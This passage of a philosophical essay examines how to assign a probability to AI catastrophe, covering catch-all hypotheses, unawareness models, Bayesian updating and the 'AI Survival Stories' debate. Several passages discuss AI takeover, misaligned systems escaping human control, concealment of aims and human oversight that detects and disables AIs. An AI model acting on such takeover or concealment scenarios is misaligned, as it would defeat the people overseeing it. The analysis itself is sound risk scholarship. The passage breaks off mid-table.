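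Elliott (2018) works out how this could be so in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*. He imagines four possible worlds that differ over two claims, φ and ψ, and a man called Iggy who can entertain φ but lacks a concept he would need for ψ. It seems reasonable to say that Iggy can also entertain not-φ, because anyone who can think φ can distinguish it from its negation. Not-φ is true in two of the worlds, one where ψ is true and one where it is false. Iggy's missing concept keeps him from telling these two worlds apart, but not-φ still includes both when he thinks it.

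Elliott's comparison with maps makes the idea less mysterious. If an X marks the spot where the treasure is buried, the absence of an X marks the places where it isn't, including places the map's owner has never visited or heard of.

This won't persuade someone who doubts that Iggy's beliefs concern a fixed set of worlds, since Elliott assumes such a set. But it does show that a person can think about everything outside a category without being able to describe all of it. We also rely on this ability when we use the category itself. If we read "AI causes a catastrophe" as a set of possible worlds, it includes catastrophes that nobody has conceived, and a forecaster has no better access to those than to unconceived futures that go well. If lack of access made "not a catastrophe" defective, it would make "catastrophe" defective too, and no wide question would remain.

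Elliott also gives the other side some support by separating everything that a person's beliefs entail from the part she can use in reasoning with the concepts she has. A forecaster's credence in not-C may cover H in the first sense without helping her prepare for H. Steele and Stefánsson study how people make decisions, so it makes sense for them to model the part she can use.

However, few gaps in AI forecasts come from missing concepts. Elliott counts someone as aware of a claim if she has the concepts to form it, even if she never forms it. By that standard our forecaster was aware of H before she read about it, since she already understood "AI", "running the world" and "living well". She was unaware of it only in Steele and Stefánsson's broader sense, because she couldn't have factored it into a decision without further reflection. Her case gives no reason to think her concepts were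 too limited to define "not a catastrophe".

The cogency worry therefore does not show that the widest reading of not-C is meaningless. Steele and Stefánsson rely on a weaker claim. They accept that a person may entertain a proposition with the form of a catch-all, and deny only that rationality obviously requires her to do so in a way that makes her possibility space match the set of all possible worlds. They would rather have someone argue for any such requirement than build it into the model.

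De Canson's alternative ties the space to what the person takes to be possible, so it matters why our forecaster left out "no catastrophe, but people don't keep control". She might believe that such a future is impossible, or it might not have occurred to her. On de Canson's proposal, only the belief would justify leaving it out.

### States that can't express the question

Economists reached a related view of negation while working on a different problem. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that standard models of knowledge can't represent unawareness in any interesting way. Given a few plausible conditions, a person in such a model who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006) avoids this result by using several sets of states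 instead of one.

Their main example is the sale of a firm. The owner knows that someone might sue the firm, but hasn't thought of an innovation that would raise its value. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. She isn't weighing "lawsuit" against "no lawsuit", so she doesn't regard a lawsuit as unlikely.

To represent this, they rank the sets of states, which they call spaces, by how much their vocabularies can express. Every state in a richer space has exactly one counterpart in each poorer space, which we find by dropping the extra vocabulary. An event starts as a set B of states in one space S, called its base space. It also takes in every state in a richer space whose counterpart is in B. They write the result as B↑, and define its negation as

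¬(B↑) = (S \ B)↑

The negation of an event contains the states in the rest of its *base space*, S \ B, and the richer versions of those states. A state in a space too poor to express the event belongs to neither the event nor its negation.

The smallest useful example has two spaces. The poorer one can express only whether AI progress stalls, while the richer one can also express whether AI causes a catastrophe.

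| State | Space | "Progress stalls" | "AI causes a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Poorer | True | Not expressible |
| No stall | Poorer | False | Not expressible |
| Stall, catastrophe | Richer | True | True |
| Stall, no catastrophe | Richer | True | False |
| No stall, catastrophe | Richer | False | True |
| No stall, no catastrophe | Richer | False | False |

"Progress stalls" and its negation cover all six states. "AI causes a catastrophe" and its negation cover four and omit the two in the poorer space. Heifetz and colleagues give a larger example with three facts, p, q and r, and a space for every subset of them, for a total of 27 states. The fact r is true in nine states, false in nine, and not expressible in the other nine. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) uses the same definition and three-way division.

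The omitted states are incomplete descriptions of futures, not a third kind of future, so they don't show that "catastrophe or not" leaves any future out. The poorer space contains only "stall", which the richer space completes in two ways, with a catastrophe and without one. *Awareness Logic* (2021) notes that an event and its negation divide up every space at least as expressive as the event's base space, though not all the spaces taken together. Anyone who has the concept of an AI catastrophe is reasoning in a space that expressive, where the two-way partition omits nothing. Heifetz and colleagues also prove that a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation, so nobody can grasp "catastrophe" without also grasping "not a catastrophe".

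The definition even helps defenders of the partition. Because of the upward arrow, a negation extends into every space richer than its base space. If we add a third space that can also express H, the states without a catastrophe split into some with H and some without, and all of them belong to "not a catastrophe", even if the forecaster has never heard of H. Because every richer state has a counterpart in the poorer space, new vocabulary can only split the old states, so growth in vocabulary is always refinement in the sense used earlier.

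A person can still rule out the relevant counterpart by mistake. Schipper (2026), in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, describes someone who knows of no illness except the common cold and concludes that her symptoms must come from a cold. When she hears of "cuppacupitis", an invented disease, she realises she concluded this too soon. Our first forecaster made the same kind of mistake when she assumed people would stay in charge unless there was a catastrophe.

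Schipper also points out that the tautology "You suffer from cuppacupitis or you do not" rules nothing out but makes the hearer aware that there is such a thing as cuppacupitis. A survey question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe can have the same effect on someone who has never considered the matter, so that she is no longer in the poorer space when she answers.

The idea that everyone is certain of "C or not-C" needs a small correction. In this model each space has its own tautology, and a person can be certain of one only if she has the vocabulary for it. Halpern and Rêgo show that, under standard assumptions, being aware of a claim is equivalent to knowing "it or its negation". So everyone who understands C is certain of "C or not-C", including anyone who can give C a credence.

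Unawareness can also be modelled without this kind of negation. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) starts from a similar idea, that people may be aware of coarse descriptions of the world and unaware of finer ones, but it treats events as members of an ordinary Boolean algebra, where "E or not-E" is the same universal event for every E.

### Where the two sides part

De Canson and her critics can agree that the actual future will be in C or in not-C, even if nobody foresaw it. Steele and Stefánsson allow that propositions may also correspond to sets of possible worlds in the traditional way, although they leave this out of their model. If propositions do correspond to such sets, either C or not-C will contain the actual future.

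They disagree about a forecaster who gives C a credence of 0.1 and K a credence of 0.9, and who has never thought of "no catastrophe, but people don't keep control". According to Steele and Stefánsson, she has no credence in that possibility because it isn't in her space, and she need not have been irrational. When she reads about H, she gets a new space and needs new credences for it. According to an orthodox Bayesian like de Canson, the possibility was in her space from the beginning, and she implicitly gave it zero by giving K the whole 0.9. Unless she thought it impossible, she should have reserved some credence for it.

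## Why a complete partition can still leave the probability unstable

Even if the defenders of the two-way partition are right that every possible future falls under C or not-C, including the futures nobody has conceived, a forecaster still has to decide how much credence to give C and how to revise it when evidence arrives. Some critics accept the partition but object that her credence of 0.10 has too little support, because both that number and how she should revise it depend on scenarios she knows nothing about. The philosopher Leonard Dung starts from a similar worry in his objection to one way of estimating AI risk, discussed in the next section.

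### Equal shares for each cell

The simplest way to assign probabilities to the cells of a partition is to treat them as equally likely. "Catastrophe" and "not a catastrophe" then get 1/2 each. But if a forecaster splits the second cell into "AI progress stalls" and "AI progress continues without a catastrophe", she has three cells, and catastrophe gets 1/3. If she instead splits catastrophe into sudden and slow kinds, it gets 2/3. The probability of catastrophe changes even though she has learned nothing about AI and has only described some of the same futures in more detail.

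It makes sense to give each face of a die the same probability because the faces are physically alike. "Catastrophe" and "not a catastrophe" have no such similarity, so the forecaster needs evidence about AI, which can be hard to apply to a cell as wide as "everything else".

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper in the philosophy of science, makes this point about the "trivially generated partition" of a hypothesis and its negation. The heliocentric hypothesis, together with some further assumptions, predicts stellar parallax, a slight yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. The negation of the hypothesis makes no such prediction, because some of the ways it could be true would produce parallax and others wouldn't. An astronomer who considers the hypothesis and its negation has covered every possibility, but the paper says she deserves no "epistemic credit"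 for that.

The paper's other example is human origins. One of four options must be true: humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. But as genetic data accumulated, researchers moved from comparing these broad options to comparing detailed theories about how much each archaic population contributed to modern humans, because the data could distinguish between those theories.

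### One piece of evidence and several answers

De Canson's recipient of the wrapped book had a reason for her credence in a kind of book she couldn't describe. Suppose our forecaster also has a good reason for starting at 0.10. When she observes some evidence E, she needs Bayes' theorem:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not-C) × P(not-C)]

The new ingredients are the likelihoods, P(E | C) and P(E | not-C), which are the probabilities of the evidence supposing that there will be a catastrophe and supposing that there won't. Each likelihood is an average over scenarios. For catastrophe,

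P(E | C) = Σ P(E | r) × P(r | C), adding up over all the routes r to catastrophe

"All the routes" includes the ones she has never thought of.

Let E be an invented finding, that several years of tests turn up no AI system that conceals its aims. Suppose this has a probability of 0.9 if no catastrophe is coming. The only route to catastrophe the forecaster has thought of is a sudden takeover, which would probably involve concealment, so on that route she gives E a probability of 0.2. If a takeover is the only way a catastrophe could happen, her new credence in catastrophe is

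0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that half of her 0.10 belongs to routes she hasn't conceived, and that they involve no concealment. A slow loss of human influence might be one of them. On these routes E has a probability of 0.9, the same as if no catastrophe were coming. The likelihood of E given catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and her new credence is

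0.55 × 0.10 / (0.55 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.055 / 0.865 ≈ 6.4%

She began with the same credence in C and saw the same test results, but her answer is more than two and a half times as high. It varies with the share of C that she gives to the unconceived routes:

| Share of C on unconceived routes | Probability of E given C | Credence in C after E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2.4% |
| A quarter | 0.375 | 4.4% |
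| Half | 0.55 | 6.4% |
| All | 0.90 | 10% |

The good test results count against the route she knows but barely change the probability of the others. They lower her overall probability of C, but when half of C is unconceived, about 5.2 of the remaining 6.4 percentage points come from routes she can't describe.

The 0.9 for not-C is also an average. If a fifth of not-C consisted of unconceived futures in which E had a probability of 0.2, the average would fall to 0.76 and the 6.4% would rise to 7.4%.

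All of these answers are coherent, and the two-way partition is complete in every case. To choose between them, our forecaster needs to have a credence in routes she can't describe and to know how likely the test results were on those routes.

### Assuming that "something else" is improbable

Barnard raised this problem when he asked Savage for the probability of heads given "something else". According to the blog post *G.A. Barnard*, Savage said that a catch-all would still be workable if one could believe "in good faith" that it was rather improbable. This seems sensible, because a small prior multiplied by a vague likelihood is still small.

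Whether a small number matters depends on how it compares with the other numbers in the formula. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show this with an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. On the first theory, which has a probability of about 1/2, every ball is marked A except one marked Z. On the second, which has a probability of about 1/4, every ball is marked B except one marked Z. The pattern continues through the 25th theory. On the last, which has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million, every ball is marked Z.

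Someone draws a ball and gets a Z. If she left out the last theory, the all-Z theory, because it was so improbable, her credence in the first theory stays at about 1/2, since every theory she kept made a Z equally unlikely. If she included the all-Z theory, the draw makes it nearly certain, and her credence in the first theory falls below one in a million.

Fitelson and Thomason's other example is a set of observations from space showing a planet with four corners. Suppose a person had given a spherical Earth a probability of 0.999999 and a tetrahedral Earth a probability of one in ten million. After the observations, she should give the sphere a probability of about one in a thousand. If she had never considered the tetrahedron, she would still be almost certain that the Earth is a sphere.

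They conclude that a Bayesian can safely ignore very implausible or unknown theories only if she is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one of the known theories she used makes the evidence reasonably likely.

Our forecaster's test results met the second condition, because they had a probability of 0.9 given not-C. With half of C unconceived, her final probability of C would have been between 1.2% and 6.9%, however likely E was on the unconceived routes. That range is wide in relative terms, but all of it is below 10%.

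Surprises are much more dangerous. Suppose something happens that had a probability of only 0.001 on every scenario the forecaster has thought of, good or bad. Among those scenarios the surprise favours neither side, so her credence in catastrophe stays at 0.10. But suppose she had also reserved 0.001 of her total credence for unconceived futures in which the surprise has a probability of 0.9. If those futures are catastrophes, her credence in C should be

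(0.099 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.9) / 0.001899 ≈ 53%

If they are not catastrophes, it should be about 5.3%. So a reserve of one part in a thousand, which Savage would presumably have called very small, makes a tenfold difference depending on which side of the partition it belongs to.

### Setting "something else" aside

Dennis Lindley, another statistician who took part in Barnard and Savage's exchange, thought Barnard was worrying needlessly. He held that a posterior distribution gives the probabilities of the hypotheses people have suggested, conditional on nothing new turning up. Maurice Bartlett objected that Lindley would be inconsistent, because he would give a new hypothesis zero probability one day and a positive probability the next. Lindley answered that he had never given it zero, because he had set aside a probability ε for other hypotheses and his distribution described the remaining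 1 − ε.

Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1. He also imagined experiments on two pennies, each giving a probability of 1/3 that the penny is unbiased. He argued that if the experimenter considered different alternatives for each penny, the two probabilities are conditional on different assumptions, and she has no reason to treat them alike. Egon Pearson suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

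It is also easy to forget that an estimate of P(doom) may depend on a list of scenarios. A forecaster might calculate a 10% probability of catastrophe given that the future follows one of the scenarios on her list. If she also assigns a 30% probability to futures outside the list, her overall probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how likely catastrophe is in those futures. Someone else could reach 10% from a different list while agreeing with her about very little.

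Philosophers of science ran into the same difficulty with the catch-all. In 1970, Abner Shimony suggested that nobody should assign it a numerical weight. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called its likelihood "utterly intractable" because we would have to predict the future course of science to find it.

Salmon's discussion of Galileo shows how much one missing theory can change a probability. Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's. This observation had a probability of 1 on Copernicus's theory and 0 on Ptolemy's, so an astronomer who knew only those two should have become certain of Copernicus's. But the phases also had a probability of 1 on Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. An astronomer who had never heard of that system would have been far too confident in Copernicus's theory, even though the observation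 was sound.

Salmon's solution is to stop asking how probable a theory is and to ask only how it compares with a rival:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all appears in the denominator of Bayes' theorem for both theories, so it cancels when we divide one theory's probability by the other's. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that doing better than known rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth. He adds that if someone thinks of a serious new alternative that also predicts the evidence, support for the old theory can fall considerably.

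Salmon's method is useful for comparing two specific AI scenarios, such as a sudden takeover and a slow loss of influence, but it can't compare C with not-C. His formula would still contain P(E | C) and P(E | not-C), which are both averages that include unconceived scenarios. Salmon could remove the catch-all because it was a third option, separate from the two theories he was comparing. A two-way partition covers every outcome, so it has no third option to cancel, and each side contains its own catch-all.

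Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, turn these ideas into a formal system called open-minded Bayesianism, which includes a catch-all but doesn't give it a definite prior. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the equations as symbols without values. In the "silent" version, every probability is conditional on the theories a person is currently considering, much as Lindley proposed. Both versions let a person calculate ratios between the probabilities of known theories, but not a numerical overall probability.

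The running example is a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips might be contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she treats this as a third hypothesis with the same prior as the others, it is now 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

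We can also keep the inspector's original question of whether the kitchen takes the precautions. The two possible answers formed a complete partition before she thought about the strips, but her likelihoods were wrong because they left out contamination. Suppose she had given contaminated strips a probability of just 1%, whatever the state of the kitchen. The probability of five positives would have been about 0.0100 for a careful kitchen and 0.0103 for a careless one. Her credence that the kitchen was careful would then have fallen from 50% to 49%, rather than to about one in three million.

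Open-minded Bayesianism can also fail to converge on the truth. A standard Bayesian who has the true hypothesis on her list will, with probability 1, end up making the same predictions as that hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions lose this guarantee, because people may endlessly propose new false hypotheses, each fitted to the data so far. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a form of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and by treating each one as though it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the Bayesian herself had, so that it gains no advantage from fitting data already known.

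The drawback of this repair is that the inspector could no longer count her five positive tests as evidence that the strips were contaminated. But it guards against a danger familiar from AI forecasting, where anyone who writes a new scenario today knows what has happened in AI so far and will make the scenario fit.

### Rival pictures that fit the same record

The essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have trouble with P(doom). It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks would roughly agree on its value given the available evidence. The probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe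 is not canonical, because models that predict disaster and models that predict safety can fit the history of AI so far equally well.

Alice and Bob are weighing two models, and catastrophe has a probability of 80% on the first and 5% on the second. Alice gives the first model a credence of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. Alice's overall probability is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%, and Bob's is 12.5%. If each year's events are equally likely on both models, these probabilities will never change. But if each year's events are twice as likely on the safer model, then after ten years Alice will be at 5.7% and Bob at 5.0%. Asteroid forecasts are like the second case, and the essay places AI forecasts in the first.

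"Catastrophe or Not" argues that averaging over many models can still leave the probability unstable, even when plenty of them are moderate. The choice of framework also affects which models look simple, and simpler models get higher priors. The essay measures a model's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it in the framework's own terms. Switching frameworks can therefore shift weight from a whole group of high-risk models to a whole group of low-risk ones. The length of the program needed to translate one framework into the other limits this shift, so the essay doesn't conclude that any probability is as good as any other.

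More evidence could even move people's estimates further apart. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who thinks in terms of AI escaping human control would take this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning safety, and raise their estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks of AI development as a risky operation worth having might see it as the warning that finally brings in regulation, and lower theirs.

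A reader objected that an event can be unprecedented without being unpredictable. Intelligent aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do to their planet. The reader thought that ordinary evidence about algorithms, economics and politics would likewise let an ideal reasoner settle the question of AI doom. The essay's author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens would understand the mechanism, but replied that people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. Even a lot of evidence doesn't help if all of it is equally likely on both sides.

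This reply's mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the evidence is equally likely on both sides. That assumption is most plausible for the bare fact that no catastrophe has happened yet, and less plausible for the rest of the record, including how AI systems behave in tests and how governments respond to accidents. Two complete models can fit all of that if people adjust them afterwards, but the adjustments lower the models' prior probabilities. In an example Salmon discusses, Copernicus's theory implied a stellar parallax that nobody could see, and his supporters made it fit by supposing that the stars were enormously far away. The theory plus that supposition made the missing parallax highly probable, but the combination had a lower prior than the theory alone, because such a distance seemed implausible at the time.

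A model of AI catastrophe or AI safety should lose credence in the same way if it needs a new supposition every year. Evidence can be useful even if both models end up with equal likelihoods, because it may have forced one side to add more suppositions than the other. The case of Copernicus is also a warning, since the awkward supposition turned out to be true.

### Past surprises as evidence

If the problem is that the forecaster knows nothing about unconceived scenarios, one reply is that her past surprises are evidence about them, as the economists Grant and Quiggin argued in 2013. If she has repeatedly come across routes to catastrophe that were new to her, she has reason to give a larger share of C to routes she hasn't come across yet.

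*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* disputes how far this kind of induction can go. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that our best fundamental theories probably have plausible rivals nobody has conceived. The paper replies that the history shows at most that people are bad at noticing such rivals *when they exist*, not that they exist in any particular case. Similarly, a person who often fails to find her keys when they are in a drawer has learned little about whether they are there today.

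Toby Ord estimated a similar kind of risk in his book *The Precipice*. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he gave "unforeseen" human-made risks about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He gave engineered pandemics the same chance and unaligned AI about 1 in 10. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each, roughly 33 times lower than for unforeseen risks.

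The 1 in 30 covers unforeseen human-made risks of every kind, so it is not an estimate for AI. Ord meant it only as an order of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put it anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. An unforeseen *AI* catastrophe also has no clear place in his table. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely, and that his 1 in 10 might or might not include deliberate misuse or a gradual handover of power to AI systems. The 1 in 10 already includes the unforeseen routes if he meant "AI catastrophe by any route", but some of them may belong in the 1 in 30 if he meant only that an AI system seizes control.

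The pattern that *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* finds in the same table can't independently confirm the figure, because both come from Ord's own estimates. Natural risks have the lowest probabilities, human-made risks have higher ones, and risks from future technology have the highest. Some readers may see this as support for the figure, since unforeseen risks presumably come mostly from future technology.

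Others distrust any such reserve. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises people who doubt every specific story about AI catastrophe but keep a "generalized, indefinite worry". It says they assume that smaller disasters in the past guarantee at least a 1% or 5% chance of a vastly larger one. The criticism is fair against someone who picks 5% because it sounds cautious, but not against someone whose reserve reflects a record of surprises.

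A good record may help our forecaster decide whether unconceived routes make up a quarter of C or half of it, which determines the row she uses in the table of test results. But to fill in that row, she also needs the probability of the test results given those routes. She could look back at routes that were once new to her and ask how well each fitted the evidence available when she first heard of it. If most fitted well, she has some reason to expect the same of the next. But her sample would be biased, because people rarely publish a route to catastrophe that the existing evidence already rules out.

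### Resilience

Defenders of the overall probability can also accept that it is unstable but deny that this is a special defect. A credence is more resilient the less it would change as further evidence or ideas arrive. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this notion, and another philosopher, James Joyce, later used it to explain how two people can have the same credence based on very different amounts of evidence.

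If you have tossed one coin a thousand times and got 500 heads, and have never tossed a second coin, your credence that the next toss will land heads may be 0.5 for both. Suppose each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability of heads at (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), your credence rises to 0.505 for the first coin and 0.917 for the second. Your initial credence of 0.5 for the second coin had low resilience, but it was still a reasonable basis for a bet on its first toss.

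Many ordinary credences are like this. A doctor may think there is a 10% chance that a patient's headaches have a serious cause, knowing that tomorrow's scan will move that close to 0 or well above a half. Nobody concludes that she should have no opinion today, but the low resilience of her credence makes the scan worth having and an irreversible treatment worth postponing. If our forecaster's 0.10 has low resilience, she has similar reasons to look for evidence that would move it and to be wary of irreversible decisions in the meantime.

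This is a good answer to the complaint that P(doom) might change next year, but it doesn't answer the LessWrong essay. Alice's credence of 72.5% and Bob's of 12.5% are highly resilient, because on the essay's assumptions no amount of ordinary evidence would move either of them. The essay's concern is that the evidence they share doesn't favour one figure over the other. People call a probability "unstable" both when it moves too easily, which is the complaint about resilience, and when it won't move at all, which is the essay's complaint.

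The two complaints also call for different remedies. A forecaster whose credence would move with better evidence should gather that evidence. Alice and Bob need to find something that their models predict differently and that would happen before the catastrophe. The essay suggests that people with rival frameworks agree in advance on observable warning signs, and on whether each sign would raise or lower the risk. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. If Alice's model makes such an event likely and Bob's makes it unlikely, each year will bring their estimates closer together, whether or not one occurs.

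## The dispute over AI survival stories, and bounds in place of a single number

Most estimates of AI risk start with ways a catastrophe could happen. In *AI Survival Stories* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead start with ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years, then estimate how likely it is that all of them fail. Critics soon asked whether their list of ways was complete.

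They count humanity as destroyed if AI causes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. (Kate Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), prompted a separate exchange about what "existential risk" should include.)

### Four ways to survive

The argument they want to test has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail:

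- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** such systems exist, and people can reliably detect and disable any that have the goal of destroying humanity.

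To find the probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that the stories fail. Writing F₁ for "technical plateau fails", F₂ for "cultural plateau fails" and so on,

P(destruction) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂ and F₃)

The paper gives figures for several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns below show the chance that each story *succeeds*, given that the ones to its left have failed. Because these chances are conditional, the stories don't need to be independent.

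| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

Because the method multiplies, modest disagreements about the stories become enormous disagreements about the result. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. A forecaster who isn't sure of her inputs also ends up with a wide range. If she puts each story's chance of success somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25, her answer can be anything from 32% to 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴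 is about 0.32.)

Hawthorne and his co-authors think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. To keep the risk of destruction under 5%, she must then be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

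The formula gives the probability that all four stories fail, which equals the probability of destruction only if nothing else could save humanity. The two premises cover every possible future, because either both are true or at least one is false. But the four stories don't cover every reason a premise might be false. For instance, AI might never become extremely powerful because a war wrecks the factories that make the chips, which is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban on research.

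### Rival AIs that hold each other in check

Dung, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), describes a future that fits none of the four stories well. Many superhuman AI systems exist and keep getting more powerful, so there is no plateau. Many or even all of them have goals that conflict with ours, so alignment has failed, and some have escaped human control. Humanity survives only because the other systems would obstruct any that tried to take over. Dung compares this to why no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far. No single person is capable of it, and a large group that wanted to kill or permanently subdue everyone else would find it hard to coordinate.

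The three philosophers had mentioned this possibility near the end of their taxonomy, in a list of odd cases that also includes rescue by God or aliens, extraordinary luck, and people merging with their AI creations. They treat misaligned AI systems "locked in stable conflict with one another" as a limit case of oversight, and add that one of their arguments against oversight applies here too. The balance between danger and safety will fluctuate as AI develops, and over thousands of years the dangerous periods add up. Dung replies that this is at best a very unusual kind of oversight, since nobody is overseeing anything, and that their arguments don't directly address it. If there are enough systems and they coordinate badly, people might be as safe as they would be after a plateau.

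The moderate optimist gives each of the four survival stories a 0.5 chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.0625. Suppose, for illustration, that she has overlooked a fifth story, the standoff between rival AIs, and that it would have a 0.8 chance of failing if the other four had failed. Her answer should have been 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.05.

The standoff has to last a very long time, so even a small annual chance of breakdown can produce a failure chance of 0.8. If it had to hold for 2,000 years, an annual chance of about 1 in 1,240 would be enough. Someone who thought the standoff sturdier and put its failure chance at 0.2 would get a product of 0.0125, a fifth of the original answer. An extra survival story can't raise the product, so leaving stories out may make the estimate too high.

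### Adding "any other way of surviving"

Dung considers an obvious reply: one can make the list complete by definition, either by adding a fifth story, "humanity survives in some way not listed above", or by broadening the existing stories until every future without a catastrophe falls under one of them. This reply applies the defence of the two-way partition from earlier sections to the survival side.

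He accepts that the list would then be complete but denies that this helps. He argues that the forecaster must have explicitly considered a scenario for it to influence her estimate. If she never thought about rival AIs, her figure for oversight will be wrong even if "oversight" logically includes them.

Suppose the moderate optimist redefines oversight as "anything else that keeps powerful, misaligned AI systems from destroying humanity". Her four stories now cover every way humanity could survive. But she is still thinking only of engineers with off switches, so she still gives the fourth story a failure chance of 0.5. If she had thought of the rival AIs, she would have multiplied that by 0.8 to get 0.4, and her answer would have fallen from 0.0625 to 0.05, even though her partition was complete either way.

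Dung is right on this point, and a defender of the partition can agree, because knowing that a partition is complete doesn't settle what probabilities to assign. He goes too far when he adds that one "cannot estimate" the probability of the leftover stories without a concrete idea of what they might be. De Canson's recipient, who knew her friend's taste for experimental literature, had reason to think that the wrapped book was something she couldn't name. A forecaster could likewise write 0.45 instead of 0.5 to allow for ways of surviving that she hasn't imagined. She would need a reason for the 0.05 difference, perhaps a record of how often people have escaped predicted disasters by means that nobody foresaw. Without such a reason, any probability she gave to "any other way of surviving" would be arbitrary.

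### The guest who may skip the party

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the standoff as a fifth survival story. But they describe it as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones, and connect it with research on scalable oversight, in which people use weaker AI systems they trust to control stronger ones. Dung's version can work even if no system is aligned, so their description doesn't fully cover it.

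They also offer a simple model of the story. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned, and if the systems bargain, the aligned ones get roughly 30% of the resources and humanity survives on that share. But they also give reasons to doubt this model. The systems might fight, the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, and the aligned ones might be weaker than their rivals. The fifth story would almost never fail in the simple model but might nearly always fail with these complications, so the moderate optimist's probability of destruction could be anywhere between about zero and 0.0625.

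Cappelen and colleagues agree "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound. They regard their taxonomy as a useful way of carving up the future, and expect others to refine it. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating the chance that a friend will come to your party. You list the obvious reasons he might skip it, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate the probability of each. In practice the estimate is fairly reliable even though it ignores unknown reasons, because you understand why people skip parties, and it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list.

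The analogy is less reassuring than it looks, partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose your list gives the friend a 20% chance of skipping, but covers only 95% of the total probability that he skips. The true chance is then 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%, so his chance of attending falls from 80% to 79%. Now suppose a list of survival stories also covers 95% of the total probability that humanity survives.

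| | From the list alone | If the list covers 95% of the ways out |
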